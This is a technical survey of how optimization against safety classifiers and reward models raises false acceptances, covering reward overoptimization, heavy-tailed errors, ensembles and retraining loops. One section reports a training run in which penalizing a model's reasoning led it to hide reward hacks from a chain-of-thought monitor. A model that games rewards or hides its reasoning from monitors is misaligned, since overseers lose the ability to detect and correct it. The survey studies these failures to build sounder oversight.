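Suppose a classifier sorts outputs into three bands and treats outputs within a band as tied. It accepts the upper two.

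| Band | Share of π0's outputs | Harmful share within the band | Share after best-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 90% | not needed | almost 0% |
| Accepted | 9.9% | 1% | 36.8% |
| Top-scoring | 0.1% | 10% | 63.2% |

Under π0, harmful outputs make up (9.9% × 1% + 0.1% × 10%) / 10% = 1.1% of accepted outputs. Best-of-1,000 selection releases an output from the top-scoring band unless none of the 1,000 draws falls in that band, which happens with probability 0.999^1000, or 36.8%. The harmful share therefore rises sixfold, to 0.368 × 1% + 0.632 × 10% = 6.7%, even though the harm rate within each band is unchanged.

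Exponential tilting has a similar effect, but the effect depends on the scores' values as well as their order. If the accepted band has a score of 0.8 and the top band a score of 1.0, the harmful share of accepted outputs rises from 1.6% at η = 0.1 to 4.2% at η = 0.05 and almost 10% at η = 0.02.

A calibration sample of 10,000 outputs contains about ten from the top band, and on average one of those is harmful. There is a 37% chance that none of them is harmful. Even if all ten were acceptable, the 95% upper bound on the band's harmful share would be 26%.

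Scoring an output takes much less work than labeling it, so developers can run the classifier on 300,000 outputs of π0 and label only the 300 or so in the top band. Those labels would measure the 10% rate to within about 3.5 percentage points, which would be enough to predict the 6.7% before anyone runs the selection.

Testing with weaker optimization is a poor substitute for testing at the strength that will be used. Gui and colleagues prove that however much the true quality of the top fraction δ of the ranking changes, the best-of-n result changes by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n of the full range. For our top band (δ = 0.001), this limit is 1% at n = 10 and 63% at n = 1,000, so a test at n = 10 would provide almost no information about that band.

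Developers also cannot safely extrapolate a trend, because it can reverse more than once as optimization increases. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that true quality either moves in one direction or reverses once. This is right for simple calibration curves, but Gui and colleagues' more general theorem allows the best-of-n result to reverse as many times as the curve does. Suppose the harmful outputs are exactly those in the top 0.01% of the ranking and those between the top 1% and the top 10%. The harmful share of selected outputs is then 9% at n = 1, 71% at n = 25, 6% at n = 500 and nearly 100% at n = 100,000.

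### Pooling different prompts

The derivation applies to one prompt at a time. Developers usually pool labels over many prompts, and a pooled calibration curve can change even under an exact tilt, because Z differs between prompts.

Suppose half of all prompts are routine and half are risky, and 0.95 is the highest score. On routine prompts, 20% of π0's responses reach it, and 0.1% of those are harmful. On risky prompts, only 1% reach it, and 5% of those are harmful. Most responses with a score of 0.95 therefore come from routine prompts, and 0.33% of all responses with that score are harmful. Strong optimization brings almost every response up to 0.95. Half of them now come from risky prompts, and the overall harmful share rises to 2.55%.

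Gui and colleagues avoid this problem by ranking each response against others to the same prompt. Best-of-n selection changes the ranks the same way for every prompt, so the pooled curve of harm against rank doesn't change. For exponential tilting, developers need separate curves for prompts with different levels of risk.

### Why trained policies depart from the ideal

Training a neural network does not produce an exact tilt. To choose each token correctly, the model would have to sum over every possible continuation, which Khalaf and colleagues note is computationally prohibitive. What happens at a given score t then depends on how training treats the harmful and the acceptable responses there:

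new odds of harm at t = old odds of harm at t × a(t)

where a(t) is the average likelihood ratio of the harmful responses at that score divided by the average for the acceptable ones. An exact tilt has a(t) = 1 everywhere. If training makes the harmful responses at some score five times as probable and leaves the acceptable ones alone, a harmful share of 1% becomes 4.8%.

Limited capacity is one reason a(t) can differ from 1. Korbak and colleagues point out that a language model may be unable to represent π*. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that when the policy class excludes π*, its own training method selects a weighted best fit to π*. Such a fit may make some responses too common and others too rare, even if they have the same score.

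A restricted policy can do better or worse than an exact tilt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with five possible outputs and a proxy reward that overrates two rare, bad ones. The exact tilt raises the true reward from 0.31 to a peak of 0.67, but stronger optimization lowers it to 0.40. A policy with only one adjustable parameter cannot concentrate on the bad outputs, and its true reward ends at 0.60. With a different proxy, whose error the restricted policy can exploit, the policy's true reward falls to 0.04 while its proxy reward is 0.87.

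**Generalization** also changes a(t). A gradient update that makes one response more likely also affects responses with similar wording, whatever their scores. If the harmful responses at a given score share a style that the model learns easily, they will become more common at that score. If refusals are easier to learn, as in the Qwen experiment with a classifier-only reward, the harmful share at high scores can fall.

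**Partial optimization** leaves the policy somewhere between π0 and π*, and a policy with nearly optimal J can still have a very different rate of rare errors from π*. The shortfall in J is exactly η × KL(π, π*), a result that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also derives. Suppose η = 0.05 and training comes within 0.01 of the best possible J. The KL divergence from π* is then 0.2, which is large enough that the harmful share could be 12% under the trained policy when it is 1% under π*.

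Results about selecting outputs with a classifier may not carry over to training against it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-n selection, but can produce a worse policy in policy-gradient training than a less accurate reward model does.

There is some evidence that calibration can hold up during real training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) studies a small Qwen model trained against a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Over 25,600 answers from the changing policy, the judge's probabilities differed from the actual frequencies of correct answers by an average of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout training. However, the run lasted only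 100 steps, and an average error of 0.074 is too large to distinguish a 1% share of harmful outputs from a 5% share.

A classifier's reliability at high scores needs to be checked separately. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that a preference model, which predicts which of two responses people prefer, was well calibrated on helpfulness data, but it treats the scores as reliable only within the range tested. When both responses scored above a threshold, the model's accuracy fell as the threshold rose.

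Developers can measure the departure from an exact tilt directly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates π* without training by drawing 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference policy and reweighting them by their exponentiated scores. If developers label π0's outputs, they can use the same method to predict the ideal policy's error rate at a given η. They can then label the trained policy's outputs to measure how far its error rate differs from that prediction, and compare the two at each score to get a(t).

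### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

In the three-band example, the highest-scoring outputs are the most harmful among the accepted outputs. Whether a real classifier behaves like this depends on its largest errors. Suppose the score is an output's true value plus an error. A very high score can come from a very good output or a very large error, and the error's tail (how quickly large errors become rare) determines which is more likely. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

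Suppose that 2% of outputs are harmful, with a true value of 0, and the rest are acceptable, with a true value of 1. The table shows what share of outputs are harmful at each of four scores. In each of the first three rows, the error distribution is the same for harmful and acceptable outputs and has a scale of 0.5. In the last row, the error's standard deviation is 0.3 for acceptable outputs and 0.6 for harmful ones.

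| Error distribution | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (light) | 0.28% | 0.005% | 0.0001% | almost 0% |
| Laplace (exponential) | 0.28% | 0.28% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom (heavy) | 0.37% | 0.28% | 0.48% | 1.3% |
| Gaussian, wider for harmful outputs | 0.25% | 1.0% | 99% | almost 100% |

The first three rows illustrate a theorem by Gui and colleagues for bounded true rewards with independent errors. With Gaussian errors, reliability keeps increasing as the score rises. With Laplace errors, it levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, the score eventually becomes uninformative as it rises, and the harmful share returns to 2%, its value under π0.

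Besides KL penalties, Kwa and colleagues analyze keeping only outputs whose score exceeds a rising threshold. If the errors in the score are independent of true utility, heavy-tailed, and sufficiently heavier-tailed than utility, the average utility of the selected outputs returns to that of the original model as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent and sufficiently light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, average utility grows without limit.

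Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of true utility, and independence is the weak point of the reassuring result. In their counterexample, utility has a standard normal distribution. The score has a Gaussian error with variance 4 when utility is between −1 and 1, and is exact otherwise. Errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of utility, but nearly all extreme scores come from mediocre outputs with large errors. (Kwa and colleagues give the limiting utility as 0. It is actually 1, because outputs near the top of the noisy range need slightly smaller errors, but it is still bounded.)

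Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine dependent errors in more detail. They prove that if utility and error are jointly Gaussian and utility has the larger variance, selecting for high scores still raises utility without limit, even though the correlation between score and utility among the selected outputs falls to zero. They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to occur on outputs of low utility, so selection drives utility to its minimum. A lighter tail makes this happen faster. If the tail probability of the error falls as the inverse square of its size, doubling the threshold cuts utility to about a quarter; if it falls as the inverse cube, doubling the threshold cuts utility to about an eighth.

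The last row of the table follows another result of Gui and colleagues. If the classifier's errors are Gaussian but vary most on bad outputs, best-of-n does worse than choosing at random once n is large enough. This is the most worrying case for a safety classifier, which may well be least reliable on unusual harmful outputs. Ordinary calibration data would not reveal the problem. In the example, fewer than one in a million of π0's outputs score above 2.5, where harmful outputs begin to dominate.

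Tests of existing reward models are only partly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined scores on 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences from a language model, then searched for high-scoring sequences. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. But these tests measured the tails of the scores, not of the errors. Gui and colleagues had correctness labels for 65 combinations of task and reward model. In six, all on the same code-generation benchmark, the top eighth of the ranking contained fewer correct answers than average.

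A finite sample also cannot rule out heavy tails. In Gui and colleagues' simulations, Student's t errors with 30 degrees of freedom looked harmless up to best-of-512, although the theory implies an eventual decline.

To handle heavy-tailed rewards, one option is to replace the KL divergence in the penalty with a higher-order Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare outputs more heavily. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, where a limit on the KL divergence can fail to do so. Squeezing scores into the range from 0 to 1 helps under a KL penalty but has no effect on best-of-n selection, because the scores stay in the same order.

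### Which errors matter when a score is exponentiated

Developers usually train a reward model to have a low average error on π0's outputs. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model to show why a low average error is not enough. Suppose 0.1% of π0's outputs are bad, with a true reward of −1, and the rest are good, with a true reward of 0. The reward model scores good outputs correctly but gives bad ones 0.5, so its mean squared error is 0.001 × 1.5², or about 0.002. At η = 0.05, tilting multiplies the odds of a bad output by e^10, or about 22,000, so 96% of the tilted policy's outputs are bad.

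*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyzes which errors matter when a neural network has to learn the reward from data. In its single-index model, each input is a list of d random Gaussian numbers, and the true reward depends on only one weighted sum of them. The network's first layer must find those weights (the "hidden direction"), and its second layer must learn how the reward varies along that direction.

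Both stages weight each training example in proportion to exp(reward/temperature), where the temperature plays the role of η. If the temperature is too low at the start, a few misleading high-reward examples dominate before the network has found the hidden direction. Higuchi and colleagues prove that a constant temperature, independent of d, is high enough. Once the first layer has found the direction, developers can lower the temperature for the second layer and the final policy.

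Their central bound on the true reward lost through errors in the learned reward is

loss ≤ (2M/η) × D × (weighted root-mean-square error)

where M is the largest size of the true reward in the region they study. The weighted error gives most weight to high-reward inputs. It ignores any constant offset, since adding 0.1 to every score leaves the tilted policy unchanged. (For a safety classifier with a fixed threshold, the same offset would change which outputs pass.) The factor D measures how well the weighted training data cover a path of policies from the one that is optimal for the true reward to the one that is optimal for the learned reward.

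The reward model therefore has to be accurate both where the true reward is high and where its own score is high. False acceptances occur only in the second region. If developers weight training examples by their true rewards, false acceptances get almost no weight. In the simple model above, each bad output would count e^−20 times as much as a good one, or about two billionths, so the weighted error would be practically zero. The bound still holds, but only because D becomes enormous. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a similar bound, with a coverage factor along the same kind of path, and conclude that developers should consider that path when choosing which outputs to label.

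Stronger optimization also requires more data. In Higuchi and colleagues' bound for weighting by true labels, the sampling-error term grows as η^−1.375 if the reward has an ordinary rounded peak, and it shrinks only as the fourth root of the number of labels. Halving η then takes about 45 times as many labels to keep that term constant, even if D stays the same. Weighting by an earlier learned reward is closer to what developers can do in practice, but it can require many more labels. If the network uses ten directions, halving η takes about 16,000 times as many labels under the general bound. These figures come from upper bounds in an idealized model, so real requirements may be much lower. Higuchi and colleagues recommend choosing η according to how much error the available data allow, even if a smaller η would be better with a perfect reward model.

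## What happened when models were optimized against learned classifiers and reward models?

Researchers need true labels for the optimized policy's outputs to find out whether a classifier's error rate stays the same under optimization. Human labels are expensive, particularly when errors are rare, so most experiments have instead measured whether the average quality of the outputs rises or falls, which is easier. A fall shows that the classifier or reward model has become a poor measure of quality, but it does not give the false-acceptance rate.

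### Human ratings of a detoxified model

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried to make a 1.4-billion-parameter language model produce less toxic text, meaning text rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. They scored its outputs with Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on online comments. A Perspective score runs from 0 to 1 and is meant to be the probability that a text is toxic.

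The researchers tried three methods, alone and in combination. The first removed documents with high Perspective scores from the model's training data. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of them. The second method filtered the model's outputs. It drew up to four continuations of a prompt and released the first one that a separate toxicity classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring of the four if none did. This is mild optimization, since it can at most quadruple a continuation's probability. The third method used a small classifier to steer the model's internal representations as it wrote.

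By Perspective's scores, these methods greatly reduced toxicity. The original model continued each non-toxic prompt 25 times, and for 44% of prompts at least one continuation scored above 0.5. The strictest training filter reduced this to 17%, and adding the output filter reduced it to 1%.

Human ratings served as the true label. For each model, at least three annotators rated each of 300 continuations. Welbl and colleagues oversampled high-scoring continuations and corrected the averages for this. Average toxicity also fell in the human ratings, and models with lower Perspective scores generally received lower human ratings.

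However, high scores became less reliable evidence of toxicity. After the strongest interventions, most continuations scoring above 0.75 were not toxic. If Perspective's scores had stayed calibrated, at least three quarters of them would have been. To see how this can happen, suppose 80% of the original model's high-scoring continuations are toxic and the rest are harmless texts that the classifier misjudges. If detoxification removes 95% of the toxic ones but only half of the harmless ones, the toxic share falls to 29%. In the notation of the previous section, a(t) is 0.1 at these scores in this example.

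The misjudged texts often mentioned identity groups. Of the continuations that scored above 0.5 under the strictest training filter, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Perspective often gives high scores to harmless mentions of these groups, and such mentions remained after much of the genuinely toxic text was gone.

This study measured classifier error on the shifted outputs, but only as the share of flagged outputs that were harmless. It gives no separate figure for false acceptances, but these cannot outnumber the outputs that human raters judged toxic. In a smaller test, Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, with 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect. With the strictest training filter, average human-rated toxicity fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for tweets in African-American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for tweets in "White-aligned" English. False acceptances could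 therefore make up at most about 2% to 4% of all outputs, although the standard errors are as large as these estimates. The share of toxic outputs that Perspective missed could have risen or fallen.

Detoxification also did harm that average measures can hide. The strictly filtered model became worse at predicting text in general, and the damage was greatest for text about and by marginalized groups. Welbl and colleagues prove that an output filter that accepts at least a fraction ε of outputs cannot raise the average prediction loss per token by more than −(log ε)/n on a document of n tokens. With ε = 1% and n = 500, the limit is 0.009, so a filter could reject every text about female actors without noticeably raising the average loss.

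### Overoptimization curves

Measuring quality at many strengths of optimization is difficult and expensive with human raters, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as true quality. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

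The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from π0. The gain in the gold score over the starting policy closely followed two curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The researchers fitted the constants α and β to the data separately for each method. A larger α means quality improves faster at first, and a larger β means overoptimization sets in sooner.

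Setting the derivative to zero gives the best stopping point. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. If quality peaks at a KL divergence of 4 (roughly best-of-150), it would return to its starting level at a KL divergence of 16 (roughly best-of-24-million). For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the whole gain is lost when the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

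The proxy score becomes misleading well before quality starts to fall. When the gold score peaks under best-of-n sampling, it has risen only half as far as it would have at its initial slope. The proxy score keeps growing roughly in proportion to d, so by then it overstates the improvement by about a factor of two or more.

Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n curve after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10. The curve predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to existing data would be.

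Independent Gaussian errors in the reward model cannot explain the decline, because selection still raises true quality when errors are that light-tailed. If quality is also Gaussian, such errors only shrink the gain by a fixed factor. For example, if the error has half the variance of quality, two thirds of the rise in the proxy score would be real. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to reward-model failures on outputs unlike the training data, though heavy-tailed errors could also cause a decline.

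The results also confirm that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimize. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same scores. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, so it had the same effect on quality as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that the result for the KL penalty may depend on their training settings.

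The same reinforcement-learning curve describes direct alignment, in which developers train a policy on people's choices between responses without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the true label. The curve's root-mean-square error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the curve, so these data don't establish the logarithmic form. Correcting for response length did not reduce overoptimization.

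Both studies measured true quality. The difference between Gao and colleagues' proxy and gold scores also shows how much the proxy overrated the optimized responses on average. This is not a false-acceptance rate, because a rise in false acceptances from 0.1% to 1% of outputs could leave the average almost unchanged. The gold model is a learned model of the same type as the proxies, so any mistakes they share count as true quality.

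### Larger reward models and more labels

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxy reward models grew, so gold scores peaked higher and after more optimization. Enlarging the policy had less effect. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started higher, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. The researchers tested only these two policy sizes and expected neither policy to be capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model.

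More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons were equally robust to best-of-1,000 selection, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. An error measured on π0's outputs may therefore help developers choose between similar reward models, even if they cannot use it to determine the error after optimization.

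The most detailed study of data size is *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026. Its gold model has 70 billion parameters, and its proxies have between 0.6 billion and 4 billion. The researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts. They used best-of-n up to n = 8,192 (a KL divergence of 8.0) and their approximation to the exponentially tilted policy.

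For each proxy, the researchers recorded the highest gold score at any n. This peak rose in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons in the training set. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak between training-set sizes, compared with 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. Growth in proportion to log M accounted for 99.0%, which is too close to 99.2% to tell which of the two fits better. The pattern also held for the larger proxies and when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

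These peaks are somewhat optimistic, because finding the best n required gold scores for the selected responses. Developers without true labels would not know when to stop increasing n.

A theorem in the same work explains why extra data bring such small returns. Suppose the true rewards of different responses are independent Gaussian variables with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, and it reveals nothing about any others. If a fraction p of responses are relevant to a given prompt, then even the best use of the data limits the average gain to

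gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the allowed KL divergence. The logarithm appears because the highest of m Gaussian rewards grows only as √(2 log m). With p = 1%, 600 comparisons can make use of a KL divergence of about 2.6, and 300,000 can make use of about 8.7. Any further KL divergence cannot raise this limit, but it can give the policy more opportunity to exploit errors in the proxy.

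The proof also identifies a reward model whose scores stay accurate on average under optimization. It scores each response by its expected true reward given all the comparisons. A policy trained on these scores has no information about the true rewards beyond the comparisons, which the scores already fully reflect. Its average true reward therefore equals its average score, no matter how strong the optimization. This guarantee averages over all the reward functions treated as possible, so it can fail for a particular one, and it assumes that their prior probabilities are right. Ordinary reward models do not satisfy it, because they are single networks fitted to the labels and can extrapolate confidently to responses unlike any in the data. For example, a network may learn that longer answers are better and continue to reward length after it has stopped helping.

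As in the original scaling experiments, the researchers measured true quality as the outcome and trained no policies. Their results suggest that collecting more comparisons from π0 is a slow way to support stronger optimization, but do not show how much data would keep the rate of false acceptances below a given level.

### Ensembles

An ensemble scores each output with several reward models and combines the results, for instance by using the lowest score. An output that one model wrongly scores highly then gets a high reward only if the others score it highly too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites work by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues as evidence that such methods reduce overoptimization. According to the title of Eisenstein and colleagues' paper, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", which is the exploitation of flaws in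 a reward.

An ensemble doesn't remove errors that all its classifiers share. Suppose each of five safety classifiers accepts 5% of the harmful outputs of π0. If their errors were independent, only about 3 in 10 million of those outputs would pass all five. But classifiers with similar architectures and training data tend to make similar mistakes. If 1% of harmful outputs pass all five, the ensemble's miss rate on π0 is at least 1%, and optimization can make those outputs more common.

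Experiments with gold reward models may underestimate this problem. Gao and colleagues note that reward models can be substantially correlated, so results from the synthetic setting may not carry over to human judgments. If a gold model shares a mistake with every member of an ensemble, the mistake counts as an improvement. Overoptimization and reward hacking also concern true quality, so a reduction in either does not show how often the ensemble accepts outputs it should reject.

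### Retraining and reweighting

Developers can also collect labels on the optimized policy's outputs and use them to retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning curve to estimate the benefit. Suppose developers divide a total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

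R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

so retraining adds βd log k. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would make the gain about 2.4 times as large.

This estimate becomes implausible for large k. By the same formula, the highest achievable gold score is proportional to k, so a hundred rounds would give a hundred times the gain of one. The formula relies on a curve whose slope is infinite at d = 0, and splitting training into many short rounds uses that part of the curve. Gao and colleagues say the curve probably fails near zero and that k must have a practical maximum. They did not run the repeated training.

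Ackermann and colleagues tested a method that needs no new labels. Their off-policy corrected reward modeling uses the original comparisons, but gives more weight to those that the current policy would be more likely to produce. Each comparison involves two responses, so its weight is the product of their likelihood ratios:

w = [π(y1 | x) / π0(y1 | x)] × [π(y2 | x) / π0(y2 | x)]

They train a policy on 100,000 samples, retrain the reward model with the new weights, and continue training from the current policy. After each retraining, they measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of from π0, because the new reward model should be more accurate near the latest policy.

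An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the true labels. The table shows how often it preferred the policy's response to a reference response. The third column is for a competing method that trains the reward model on the policy's new outputs, using synthetic labels instead of human or gold labels.

| Policy and task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | New outputs, synthetic labels | Reweighted, three stages |
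|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 57.1% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 72.8% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | not tested | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | not tested | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3% | 23.6% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 60.8% | 69.5% |

Reweighting did better than ordinary training in all six cases. The first row averages three training runs, and the others come from one run each. With reweighting, the win rate also rose from 57.0% to 70.4% when GPT-4.1 nano provided both the training labels and the final judgments.

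The new-outputs column does not show that retraining on fresh human labels would fail, because synthetic labels can repeat the reward model's mistakes, whereas Gao and colleagues' estimate assumes correct labels in each round. The results also varied a lot across runs, with a standard deviation of 9.7 percentage points for the smallest Pythia model, more than the difference from ordinary training.

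In a separate comparison with one run per method, about two thirds of the reweighting method's improvement came from moving the reference point for the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model. Ordinary training had a win rate of 59.6%, moving the reference point raised this to 67.5%, and the full three-stage method reached 71.7%. Weakening the KL penalty alone also helped, but less than the full method.

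The weights used in the experiments were also far from the theoretical ones. Each theoretical weight is a product of two ratios, so if each ratio can reach 100, as under best-of-100 selection, the weight can reach 10,000. The method's error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. To keep a few comparisons from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. Powers up to 0.03 gave similar win rates. The experiments show that a very gentle correction can improve the policy, but they don't test whether exact likelihood ratios would produce an accurate reward model for the shifted outputs.

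Ackermann and colleagues measured reward-model error directly in a toy problem, but in their language-model experiments they measured only the quality of the responses. In the toy problem, the policy chose a point in a two-dimensional space, the true reward was a known function with many peaks, and the reward model was a network with four hidden units. They measured how often this network correctly ranked two of the current policy's choices. Its accuracy declined quickly as the policy moved, and true reward eventually fell. Reweighting with unflattened ratios improved accuracy near the new policy, and after three rounds the policy was close to optimal.

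### The Gemini 4 Argon training incident

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way to earn a good grade without doing the task as intended. Models often mention a shortcut in their reasoning before taking it, so developers can detect shortcuts by looking for these mentions.

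Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives results from a small run that did not contribute to any production model. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

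Someone who counted only the solutions whose reasoning mentioned a hack would have concluded that hacking had fallen sharply. The detected rate is the actual rate multiplied by the chance of detecting each hack, so it can fall because hacks become rarer or harder to detect. The share of hacks missed by this method would have more than tripled.

We can combine the figures if we assume the number of hacks grew by the same 26% as the features associated with them. For every 1,000 hacks at the start, 888 were mentioned and 112 were not. By the end there would be 1,260, with 801 mentioned and 459 not. Detected hacks would have fallen by 10% while undetected ones quadrupled. The 61% fall is much larger than 10% because it measures how often certain words appeared, and a model can mention a hack using fewer of those words.

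Unlike the reward-model experiments, this incident gives a detector's error rate before and after optimization, if we treat a mention of the hack as the detector. The true label is less certain than in an experiment with a gold model, because features associated with hacking are only indirect evidence that a hack occurred.

The evidence is also limited because Google analyzed a single existing run after the fact instead of running a controlled test, so we can't tell how much the results would vary if developers repeated the run. In a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This comparison is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacks less, but weaker evidence that it caused the 26% rise in hacking, because training against an imperfect grader can encourage hacks even without a penalty on reasoning.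 A controlled test would start several copies of a model from the same point, apply the penalty to a random half, and check every solution for hacks without relying on the reasoning.

Dragan and Popa give the incident as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The figures may not apply to a safety classifier that reads final responses. A model can stop mentioning a hack in its reasoning and still submit the same solution, but to get a harmful response past a response classifier, it has to change the response itself, which may make the response less harmful.

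## When does retraining the classifier on the shifted outputs settle down?

When developers alternate between retraining a safety classifier and training the policy against it, each new classifier gives the policy a new target, so the loop might never end. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it settles down if the outputs respond weakly enough to changes in the classifier. They start with an ideal version of the loop, in which developers have unlimited labelled data and always find the best classifier for it. The successor of a classifier θ is then

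G(θ) = the classifier with the lowest expected loss on D(θ)

### Stability and optimality

A classifier is performatively stable if G(θ) = θ, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other classifier has a lower performative risk, PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)). Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is much easier to check. Developers need data only from D(θ) to check whether θ is stable, but to show that it is optimal they would have to compare every classifier on the distribution it would produce.

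Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two properties differ. Before each toss we see a feature X, which is either +1 or −1. A classifier predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX. Its prediction influences the coin, which lands heads with probability

1/2 + μX + εθX

where μ is the natural effect of the feature and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence. With squared loss, the two solutions are

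stable: θ = μ/(1 − ε)

optimal: θ = μ/(1 − 2ε)

Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. A classifier fitted to tosses that no prediction has influenced has θ = 0.2. Repeated retraining raises this to 0.24, then 0.248, approaching the stable value of 0.25. When X is +1, the stable classifier predicts heads with probability 75%, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal classifier has θ = 0.333. It is overconfident, predicting heads with probability 83% in the same case when the coin lands heads only 77% of the time. Its average loss is still slightly lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188, because its more extreme predictions make the coin more predictable. Developers who only retrain would not discover this, since θ = 0.25 has the lowest loss on the tosses they observe.

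### Sensitivity, strong convexity and smoothness

Whether retraining converges depends on three numbers. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the classifier changes:

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖

The right-hand side uses the straight-line distance between two sets of parameters. W is the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance. If we think of one distribution as a pile of earth, W is the smallest average distance we would have to move the earth to turn it into the other. If changing a parameter by 1 moves every data point by 0.5, then ε is 0.5.

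The strong convexity of the loss, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. For a data point z and any two classifiers, a γ-strongly convex loss satisfies

loss(z; θ) ≥ loss(z; θ′) + slope at θ′ × (θ − θ′) + (γ/2) ‖θ − θ′‖²

If γ is large, a slight change in the data moves the best classifier only a little. With γ = 0, the loss may be flat, and the same change can move the best classifier a long way.

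If the loss has joint smoothness β, moving either the data point or the classifier by a distance r changes the slope of the loss by at most βr. For the squared loss (y − θ)², both γ and β equal 2.

Developers can raise γ by adding a penalty on large parameters, but the classifier then fits its data less closely. Rescaling the parameters does not help. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) notes that doubling every parameter halves both ε and the smoothness in the data, β, and divides γ by four. The ratio εβ/γ, which determines whether retraining converges, therefore stays the same.

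### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues prove that for any two classifiers,

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖

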